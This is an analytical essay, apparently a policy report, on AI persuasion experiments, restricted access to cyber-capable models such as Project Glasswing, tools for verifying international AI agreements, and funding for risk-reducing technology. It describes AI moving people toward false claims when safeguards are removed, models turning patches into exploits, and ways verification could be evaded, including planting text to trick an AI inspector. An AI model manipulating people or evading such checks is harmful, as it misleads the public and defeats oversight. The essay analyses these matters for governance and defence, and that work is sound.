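The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them, but any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

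The AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Without limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. This suggests that the number of claims matters more than their accuracy, but doesn't prove it, because the limits changed the AI's speed, message length and number of claims all at once.

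In a fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by 21p.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics permanently. It could still affect a vote soon afterwards, or an official's decision that day on whether to approve a dangerous AI system. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

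### How to tell informing from manipulating

An AI can debunk or promote a conspiracy theory in the same way, by giving people a lot of relevant-looking information. In 2026 Costello and another group of colleagues asked GPT-4o to argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, it was as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to spread them.

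Developers could turn this result into a test. Let *T* be how far an AI moves people towards a true claim when it argues for one, and *F* how far it moves them towards a false claim when it argues for one. *T* + *F* then measures how persuasive the AI is, and *T* − *F* measures how much its persuasiveness favours the truth. If *T* and *F* are both 12, the AI is equally persuasive whether the claim is true or false, but if *T* is 12 and *F* is 3, it mostly helps people who are arguing for true claims.

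Users' impressions are a poor test of whether an AI is misleading them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Checking each claim isn't enough either, because true statements can all favour one side. Forethought proposes "flip tests", in which testers change only which company, ideology or client holds a position in a scenario. The AI is biased if its verdict changes with the name. Testers could also check whether people who used a tool make better predictions afterwards, or can explain the opposing view well enough to satisfy its supporters.

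These tests work less well for moral questions, where nobody has an answer key to separate *T* from *F*. Researchers could at least have the same AI argue for two rival moral theories to similar audiences. If it converts about as many people to each, the converts' agreement is no evidence for either theory. That would be a serious problem for any plan to have AI do philosophy and let people approve the results.

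### Will decision-makers use these tools?

Governments may not use forecasts even when they are accurate. In 2010 American intelligence agencies set up a classified prediction market, in which analysts bet on world events. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found in 2018 that its forecasts were more accurate than those in the agencies' own reports, yet the agencies closed it in 2020. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz later blamed bureaucratic obstacles more than any weakness in the forecasts. Britain started a similar platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020, and within about a year it had attracted some 1,300 forecasters from across government. That shows officials were interested, but it doesn't show that the forecasts changed any ministers' decisions.

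In 2015 Taiwan's government used Polis, an online deliberation program that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, to find common ground on regulating Uber. The points of agreement influenced the new rules, but officials had no duty to follow the results, and they used the process less in later years.

Leaders have reasons to avoid tools that record their mistakes or weaken their case for policies they have already chosen, while campaigns and fundraisers have an obvious reason to buy AI that changes minds. The market may therefore produce persuasive AI before AI that improves judgement, even though both depend on much the same models.

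Forethought suggests building fact-checking into websites and browsers, or selling it to experts whose work others rely on. People could then benefit from it without using it themselves, as they do from weather satellites. That could work for the public, but a president or company head still has to decide whether to believe an unwelcome forecast. Someone who first consults a forecasting tool in a crisis won't know how far to trust it, so governments would need to try it on routine questions first and track its accuracy.

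## Does it help to give defenders the strongest models first?

AI developers have already tried differential access in cybersecurity, which means giving chosen users, usually defenders, earlier or fuller use of a capability than others. It suits cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much the same skills, which makes those skills hard to filter out of a model. Developers can instead leave the skills in and restrict who can use them.

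A developer has roughly three options, which get stricter as the model gets more dangerous. It can promote access to a low-risk model by releasing it openly or paying defenders to adopt it. For a riskier model, it can manage access by checking customers' identities and giving each one only the functions it needs. For the most dangerous models, it can deny access by default and make exceptions for a few closely monitored defenders. Organizations without access can still benefit. For example, a government agency could use the model to stage a realistic attack on a power company and then tell the company how it got in. Denying everyone access is risky because attackers may steal the model or build a similar one while defenders remain unprepared.

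To choose defenders, the developer needs to know how many people depend on an organisation and whether it can use the model competently and securely. A browser maker does well on both counts. A small water company may be just as critical but have no security staff, so someone else might have to run the model for it. An independent researcher protects no vital system but may find flaws in software that millions of people use.

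### Who had access in 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that Anthropic considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would provide up to $100 million in usage credits.

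About 50 organisations had access at first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The company released Fable 5 the same month, so the public waited about two months for a model of this class. Because of the model's safeguards, the public still can't use its full cyber skills.

OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. When it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Most of the evidence on results comes from Anthropic, which publishes running counts of the flaws it has found and reported.

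Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

### How long does the head start last?

For a single flaw, the protected period is

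P = L − (F + R + I),

where *L* is the time until attackers get a comparable model, *F* is the time defenders take to find and check the flaw, *R* is the time to repair it and *I* is the time users take to install the repair. If *P* is negative, attackers can exploit the flaw for that long before the repair is in place.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated *L* for open-weight models, which attackers can run without supervision. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two of these models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that the two models trailed by 4 to 7 months,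 compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of a model four months older.

Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had patched yet, so the typical patch may take much longer. The table also uses Anthropic's deadlines for publishing a flaw, which apply even if nobody has patched it. The 30 days to find and check a flaw and the further 30 to install the patch are assumptions.

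| Time to repair | Protected period if attackers are 4 months behind | Protected period if attackers are 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (average reported in May) | 46 days | 136 days |
| 30 days (deadline for serious flaws from January 2027) | 30 days | 120 days |
| 90 days (deadline in 2026) | −30 days | 60 days |

A four-month head start is therefore enough if defenders work quickly, but not if each repair takes three months.

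The lag could also be longer or shorter than AISI's estimate, which the institute says is not a forecast of when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, was well behind the leading American models at offensive tasks, though ahead of GLM-5.2. But in August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known flaws.

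If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, defenders' head start lasted less than five months. One test of known flaws isn't enough to establish the match, especially since the model's developer, Z.ai, published the score itself. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. The average repair takes about that long, so the delay leaves defenders no time to find new flaws or install patches.

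Some attackers may not have to wait for a comparable model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. Weaker models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although more attempts won't help with a step the model can't do.

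Theft would end the defenders' head start early. If thieves had a 10 per cent chance of stealing the restricted model each month, it would have a 66 per cent chance of staying secure for four months and 48 per cent for seven. Attackers might also train a cheaper model on the restricted model's answers or take over a trusted user's account. Each new organisation given access adds another account to protect, so the developer has to weigh wider protection against a greater chance of misuse.

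### Finding flaws is faster than repairing them

Anthropic has also used its models to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It sends some findings to outside security firms for checking and others directly to the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives the figures for November, and the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives those for June.

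| | Reported in June | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of unpatched reports rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers patched roughly 100 flaws a month between the two counts. At that rate, clearing the existing reports would take more than three years even if no new ones arrived. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are duplicates or describe harmless bugs.

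*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, is much more critical. It points out that Anthropic's public ledger lists only 217 flaws as fixed, just 15 more than in September, while 11,813 new findings arrived. Anthropic's two counts of fixed flaws therefore differ.

False alarms leave maintainers less time for repairs. Outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but maintainers can disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, said in early November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck found that, of the 34 published reports, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities,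 confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine.

Anthropic accepts that checking and patching are now the bottleneck. Some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly, and it tries to include a proposed patch with each one. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 because different models increasingly find the same bugs. The shorter deadline is sensible if attackers are about to find them too, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to write patches, and publishing an unrepaired flaw helps every attacker who hadn't found it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is also moving to 30 days but won't reach it until January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious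 Bugs* (2026).

Repairs go faster when organisations work on their own code. Anthropic reported that customers used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Giving such organisations early access therefore seems a good use of a short head start. For volunteer projects, paying people to check and repair flaws would probably help more than finding thousands more.

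### When does repairing flaws favour defenders?

The offence-defence balance is how much a technology helps attackers relative to defenders when both use it. With AI, this balance could eventually favour defenders in cybersecurity, because software makers can scan programs before releasing them and a properly repaired flaw stays repaired. Until then, an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw to break in.

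Suppose a network has 50 serious flaws and an attacker's model has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or over 99 per cent. If defenders repair half of the flaws, the chance is still 93 per cent. It falls to 41 per cent once they have repaired 45. The first repairs therefore provide little protection on their own, so it is important to have safeguards that don't depend on finding every flaw, such as a second login check and detailed records of network activity.

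A repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, at about $2,000 each. Releasing a patch reduces the expected number of users that attackers can reach only if

s × e < q,

where *s* is the share of users who don't install it in time, *e* is the chance that attackers exploit the flaw once the patch reveals it, and *q* is the chance that they would have found and exploited it anyway. If *e* is 80 per cent and *q* is 40 per cent, the patch helps as long as fewer than half of users are slow to install it. If *q* is only 10 per cent, no more than one user in eight can be slow. As capable models spread, *q* rises, which strengthens the case for repairing flaws even in software that people update slowly.

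### Who gets left out, and who decides?

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 partners after its June expansion. A hospital that isn't a partner can still benefit when Microsoft repairs Windows. But it has to pay staff who can install the repair without disrupting patient care, even if it can use an AI model for free. Anthropic offers free scans to critical open-source projects, but the Atlantic Council argues that efforts to find flaws will probably fail if they ignore whether projects can respond.

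Access lists also give power to whoever controls them. In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries that governments will use real security risks to take control of frontier AI through informal deals with a few companies. He thinks some government control is inevitable and wants it divided between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies.

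In June, Washington blocked foreign access to Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, as South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported. A defender that relied on the model would have lost it. That risk is also a reason for defenders to keep an open-weight model available, since nobody can withdraw it.

The software developer Simon Willison supported Anthropic's original restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), accepting that the software industry needed time to prepare. A column in Lawfare calls the effort to keep such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. These positions are compatible if the restriction is temporary and defenders use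 the time to secure their systems. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make the access list fairer. The restriction should also have an expiry date, because once attackers can download an equally capable model, it mainly affects people who follow the rules.

### What would show a net gain?

Counts of discovered flaws can't show whether defenders are safer. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. It treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but the number exploited would also be low if defenders had repaired the important flaws in time.

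For a better test, researchers could have the next strong open-weight model search the April 2026 versions of many programs, then check which of the flaws it finds still exist in the versions people are running. Suppose 70 per cent of the flaws are gone from programs that Glasswing scanned, compared with 40 per cent from similar programs that it didn't scan. The 30-percentage-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of what early access achieved, provided the two groups had similar resources to begin with.

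If more organisations qualify for access than a developer can admit at once, the developer could choose the first group by lottery and compare later break-ins in that group with those at organisations still waiting. It should also track the downsides, including misuse of trusted accounts and the hours maintainers spend on false reports. Software makers that distribute updates automatically can often see which versions their customers run, so they could report how long customers take to install updates.

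## Can the means of verifying AI agreements be ready before they are needed?

Giving defenders the strongest models first gains them a few months. A longer delay would require rival companies and countries to slow down together, and each would want proof that the others were slowing down too. Verification means checking that a party is keeping an agreement, without having to trust that party. Most tools for verifying AI agreements are still at the research stage.

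### Why rivals who want restraint may still race

Suppose two countries would both rather hold back a dangerous kind of AI than race to build it. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither country gains by racing if the other holds back, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. But a country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* expects 4q from holding back and 3q + 2(1 − q) from racing, so it should hold back only if *q* is above two-thirds. If each country is only 60 per cent sure that the other will hold back, both will race, and each will get 2 instead of 4.

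Now suppose the country has a chance *d* of detecting a cheating rival early enough to join the race and get 2 instead of 0. It should then hold back if

q > 2(1 − d) / (3 − 2d).

If *d*, the chance of detection, is 80 per cent, the confidence needed falls from 67 per cent to 29 per cent. Detection must come early, because finding a secret data centre after the model is finished doesn't help much.

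*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that caution by only one country may also do little good. If a country stops its AI from helping terrorists make weapons, the terrorists may be able to use another country's AI. The cautious country has then weakened its own industry and still faces the danger.

Verification tools need to exist before the negotiations because they determine which agreements are possible. The Institute for Progress thinks governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. With better tools, they could limit only the most dangerous work. Governments also need time to attack a monitoring device and find its weaknesses before they rely on it for their security.

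### The precedent of nuclear test detection

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and outlined a worldwide network of monitoring posts to police a ban on nuclear tests. New American data soon suggested that underground explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. In 1959 the US Advanced Research Projects Agency began Project Vela to improve detection. The project developed satellites to detect explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and funded seismology research, including about 120 standard seismograph stations around the world.

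By 1963 seismologists could detect many underground explosions, but they couldn't reliably distinguish the smaller ones from earthquakes. The United States therefore asked for seven inspections of suspicious sites a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. That August, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations from outside. They left underground tests legal, and the superpowers went on to conduct more than a thousand. The first Vela satellites reached orbit in October, a week after the treaty took effect.

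In 1976, an international group of scientists began designing a global system for sharing seismic data. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also covers underground tests, opened for signature in 1996, 38 years after the Geneva meeting. Its monitoring network was still unfinished when it detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006.

Technology was not the only obstacle in 1963. Many American officials wanted to keep testing, and the dispute over inspections was partly political. But after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made leaders more willing to compromise, they banned the tests they could already detect.

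AI training is harder to monitor than nuclear testing in one way, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground while a training run can look much like any other use of a data centre. But large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide.

### What each method could establish

Baker and colleagues say inspectors must check both that declared chips are used as their owners claim and that nobody is using many undeclared chips. A cheat will try to evade whichever check is weaker. The paper covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, since monitoring smaller ones would be more intrusive and need greater precision.

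| Method | What it could establish | What it could expose | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chips | How many advanced chips a country has and where | The size and location of data centres | Partial sales records and satellite images, but no complete register |
| On-chip mechanisms | Which code and models a chip ran | Everything on the chip, unless it releases only a limited report | Basic features are common, but not secure enough against a hostile government |
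| Monitoring power and networks | Whether declared work explains a data centre's activity | Little from power meters, but models and data from network devices | Ordinary meters exist, but tamper-proof systems need development |
| Classifying workloads | Whether chips are training a model or running one | The general type of work | Promising when operators are honest |
| Checkable training records | How a declared model was trained | Code, data and the model, unless a secure computer does the checking | Early research |
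| Inspection by people | Whether sites, documents and staff accounts agree | Whatever inspectors see or staff disclose | Usable now, with uncertain results |

**Accounting for chips** starts with the few companies that make them. The Institute for Progress wants American officials to keep a register of chip sales, and intelligence agencies to use satellite images and infrared sensors to look for unreported data centres. A chip could also help prove its location by replying quickly to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away.

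Small errors in the count matter. If inspectors can account for 98 per cent of a country's two million advanced chips, the missing 40,000 are enough for a large secret project. A register of American sales also misses chips made elsewhere. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it was allowed to buy while it tried to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Export controls may therefore slow China down while making its chips harder to count.

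**On-chip mechanisms** could ensure that a chip starts only with approved software, then produce a signed record of what it ran. Nvidia's chips already have limited features of this kind. The main weakness is that the inspecting country has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, either of which could add a hidden flaw. Older chips may be too insecure for this purpose and need replacing, so even a good design would take years to spread.

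Monitoring power and networks can work with existing chips. Inspectors would estimate how much electricity the declared work should use and compare the estimate with the metered use. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and the estimate is accurate only to within 3 per cent, its operator could hide the work of about 3,000 chips. Devices that intercept the data passing between chips could reveal much more, but they would handle the company's most valuable secrets. Both sides would need to inspect such a device and agree that it could report violations without leaking the data. The strongest versions of these devices would also require new hardware next to the chips.

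**Classifying workloads** means using these measurements to infer what the chips are doing. Large training runs synchronize many chips, which produces coordinated peaks in power use, while serving customers often uses less power, more evenly. The Institute for Progress reports early evidence that the two may be trivial to distinguish when nobody disguises them. An operator could make training look like ordinary service, but this would probably waste computing power.

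A larger problem is that the type of workload doesn't reveal its purpose. A thousand AI agents designing a more powerful model would look much like a thousand agents working for customers. The institute admits that some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as one that allows reinforcement learning only for improving alignment.

**Checkable training records** would let inspectors repeat parts of a training run. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data used in between. Inspectors would then rerun a random sample of steps and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of the steps is false and they check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false step is about

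1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5 per cent of the steps are false, 60 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false step, but the chance falls to 6 per cent if only 0.1 per cent are false. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching a large secret change than a small amount of dangerous training data. Chips also don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences that a cheat might exploit.

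The checking could take place on a small group of computers that both sides guard. Alternatively, a zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing the model, that a particular model produced an output, but this currently takes far too much computing power. Prizes might help, since an earlier industry-funded competition made this kind of cryptography between 2.3 and 11.3 times faster on average, depending on the category.

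Inspection by people needs the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technical tools. Governments could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent. If 20 people know, it is 18 per cent. Both chances would be lower in a country where informants fear for their families. Whistleblowing will also become less reliable as AI takes over research, because fewer people will need to know what a project is doing.

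A trusted AI system could replace some human inspectors. It would examine confidential material, report only whether the agreement had been broken, and then have its memory wiped. But the company under inspection might plant text in the material to trick the system.

Baker and colleagues think countries could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on staff and intelligence work. If each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88 per cent chance. But the layers could fail together, because a secret data centre run by a few loyal staff would have no monitoring devices and probably no whistleblowers. The researchers describe their paper as early work without formal peer review, and expect the hardware layers to remain open to evasion until there is substantial progress.

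### Demand for verification in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from employees of frontier AI companies, asked for US help with pacing AI development and made the shortage of tools for doing so a public issue. It said that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It called for an international effort to develop these tools.

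Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By an informal count in the same post, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, so people could sign it whether or not they thought one was necessary. The signatures therefore don't show how many employees would accept a particular limit on their work.

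Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter understated the danger. He argued that security measures and oversight would be futile once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. If he is right, verification would help enforce a halt but couldn't make continued development safe.

The following month, the Institute for Progress estimated that barely 50 people in the world worked on technical AI verification, by a generous count. It recommended a consortium of government, companies and donors to pay for prototypes and provide hardware for testing. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which few independent researchers can afford. The institute also wants the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the successor to the agency behind Vela, to run a verification programme.

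One of the institute's better proposals is a competition in which teams run real AI work on small groups of chips under mock agreements. Teams would win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. This should expose weaknesses that a developer testing its own device would miss, though the institute acknowledges that a national intelligence service would be a much tougher opponent.

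The institute prefers to start quickly under American leadership, even though this might make other governments trust the technology less. That seems reasonable for early prototypes, but Chinese engineers would need to take part before the designs were final, because China is unlikely to accept sealed American devices in its data centres.

### What the United States and China have agreed

President Trump and President Xi agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with further talks due by November. But the White House announcement didn't specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the countries would share (InfoCom, 2026).

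Even a warning system needs some domestic monitoring. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other.

US Treasury Secretary Bessent said in a November speech that the US and China planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Shared tests would help with verification, because inspectors can't check a limit on dangerous capabilities until both sides agree how to measure them.

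After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Compliance would be very hard to verify by monitoring large data centres, because a military system may need only a few chips, and its operators could remove the human approval step by changing the software. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December.

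### Could verification do more harm than good?

The same devices that check compliance with an agreement could help a government spy on companies or control what people do with computers. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Some on-chip mechanisms could also block forbidden work, so whoever controlled them might be able to disable a rival's data centres.

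Limiting verification to very large projects would exempt most researchers and all personal computers. Designers could also build devices that report violations but can't stop a chip from working, or require several parties to approve any enforcement. These precautions reduce the danger but don't remove it, because a government could later lower the size threshold. So external devices, which people can remove when an agreement ends, seem preferable to permanent controls inside chips.

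Algorithmic progress makes verification harder by reducing the number of chips needed to train a given model. The Institute for Progress cites evidence that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in a year, 1,000 in two years and 100 in three. An agreement that monitors only projects with thousands of chips would by then miss the project training it.

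Countries could lower the computing-power threshold for monitoring as training becomes more efficient, but each reduction would make monitoring more intrusive. They could also require developers to encrypt a dangerous model so that it runs only on approved chips, although this wouldn't stop someone from training a similar model independently. Checks based on computing power are therefore best suited to delaying the most advanced systems for a few years while people prepare defences.

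Better tools also won't make leaders want an agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a working monitoring network but hasn't entered into force because several countries, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026).

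But political will can change faster than engineers can develop and test new devices. The test ban treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis by less than a year, whereas the Vela program took about four years to launch its first satellites. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a crisis made governments want an agreement by then, they would probably have to rely on chip registers, simple power meters, inspectors and whistleblowers. Work on these could begin now at modest cost, while researchers develop methods that reveal fewer secrets.

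## Which ways of funding speed up risk-reducing technology?

A company that builds a device for inspecting AI data centres has almost nobody to sell it to until governments sign an agreement that requires such devices. Many protective technologies lack customers for similar reasons. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain the problem for vaccines in *Advance Market Commitments*. A vaccinated person also protects neighbours who paid nothing, and the people in most danger may be too poor to pay. Once a company has spent the money to develop a vaccine, governments press for a lower price, which economists call the hold-up problem.

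Demand that appears only after a disaster makes things worse. Suppose a company would earn a profit of *V* from its product right after a disaster that has a yearly chance *h* of happening. If investors discount future income at a yearly rate *r*, the product is worth about

V × h / (h + r)

today. With a profit of $1 billion, a 2 per cent yearly chance and a discount rate of 8 per cent, that comes to $200 million. If the company expects governments to force it to halve its profit in the emergency, the value falls to $100 million. It won't then spend $150 million on development, even if the product would save society tens of billions.

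### Paying for effort or paying for results

Funders can pay for the work itself, usually through grants. Economists call this push funding. A compute grant gives researchers time on expensive chips instead of money. A focused research organisation is a temporary non-profit with a full-time team and one technical goal, usually one too large for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a start-up.

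Pull funding pays only for results. A prize rewards whoever reaches a goal. With an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or that nobody yet makes in sufficient quantity.

A prize can cost a funder as much as grants would. A team that must spend $10 million for a 10 per cent chance of success needs a prize of at least $100 million to break even on average, and the same money would fund ten such teams through grants. But researchers usually know their own chances better than the funder does, and a prize gives those with poor ideas a reason to stay out. Somebody still has to finance the work before the prize is awarded, which few academics can do. Kremer and colleagues therefore want pull funding, such as prizes, to supplement grants, not replace them.

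### What $1.5 billion bought

The best-documented purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that the World Health Organization estimated was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards the vaccines. Gavi, an international organisation that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, ran the scheme.

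Gavi projected a need for 200 million doses a year. A company that promised *X* million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each, could claim X/200 of the fund. According to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010, which entitled each to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. The fund paid this as a bonus of $3.50 a dose on top of the ordinary price, so each company would get $7 for roughly its first 64 million doses and $3.50 for the other 236 million. Each contract was worth about $1.28 billion, or $4.25 a dose, before later price cuts.

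Tying the money to capacity was important because if the fund had just added a bonus to every dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and still collected all the money, only more slowly.

By June 2020 the contracts covered 1.75 billion doses, and the Serum Institute of India had agreed to supply some of them at $2 a dose. Kremer and colleagues report that more than 150 million children had received the vaccine by early 2020, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Gavi (2020) said that the scheme had "achieved everything it set out to do".

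In *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières accepts that the commitment's money increased vaccine supply but denies that it accelerated research. One pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and other manufacturers had started developing theirs before the commitment existed. Pfizer and GSK received 82 per cent of the fund. They expanded production cautiously, and shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

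The main evidence that the commitment sped up vaccination is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without one. Vaccination rates in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for pneumococcus than for rotavirus. Kremer and colleagues calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine at the rotavirus vaccine's pace. But they measure the pneumococcal rollout from 2008. Measuring from 2000 would erase the advantage, although that would be a harsh test because the early vaccine targeted strains common in rich countries.

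Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment, concede that nobody knows what would have happened without it. They argue that the vaccine saves lives so cheaply that even a small chance of faster adoption justified the cost. The commitment probably sped up factory construction, but it can't have done much for the original research, since suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials.

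MSF also thinks a starting price below $3.50 would have attracted the companies. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one company would probably have taken less. But they estimate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 per cent risk that the companies would refuse, because a refusal would have led to so many deaths. The cheaper Indian vaccine isn't conclusive evidence for pull funding, since its developers also received substantial grants.

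### What could a funder promise to buy in AI?

Gavi's commitment worked as a contract because it specified minimum technical criteria beforehand and an independent committee decided which vaccines met them. An AI version also needs criteria set in advance and an independent committee to apply them, which many safety problems lack.

| Problem | Result a funder could specify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
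| Insecure software in critical systems | A component with a machine-checked proof of security that survives attack by experts | The proof may omit a property that matters |
| Checking how data centres use AI chips | A monitoring device that a hostile team can't fool | A government may attack it with greater skill |
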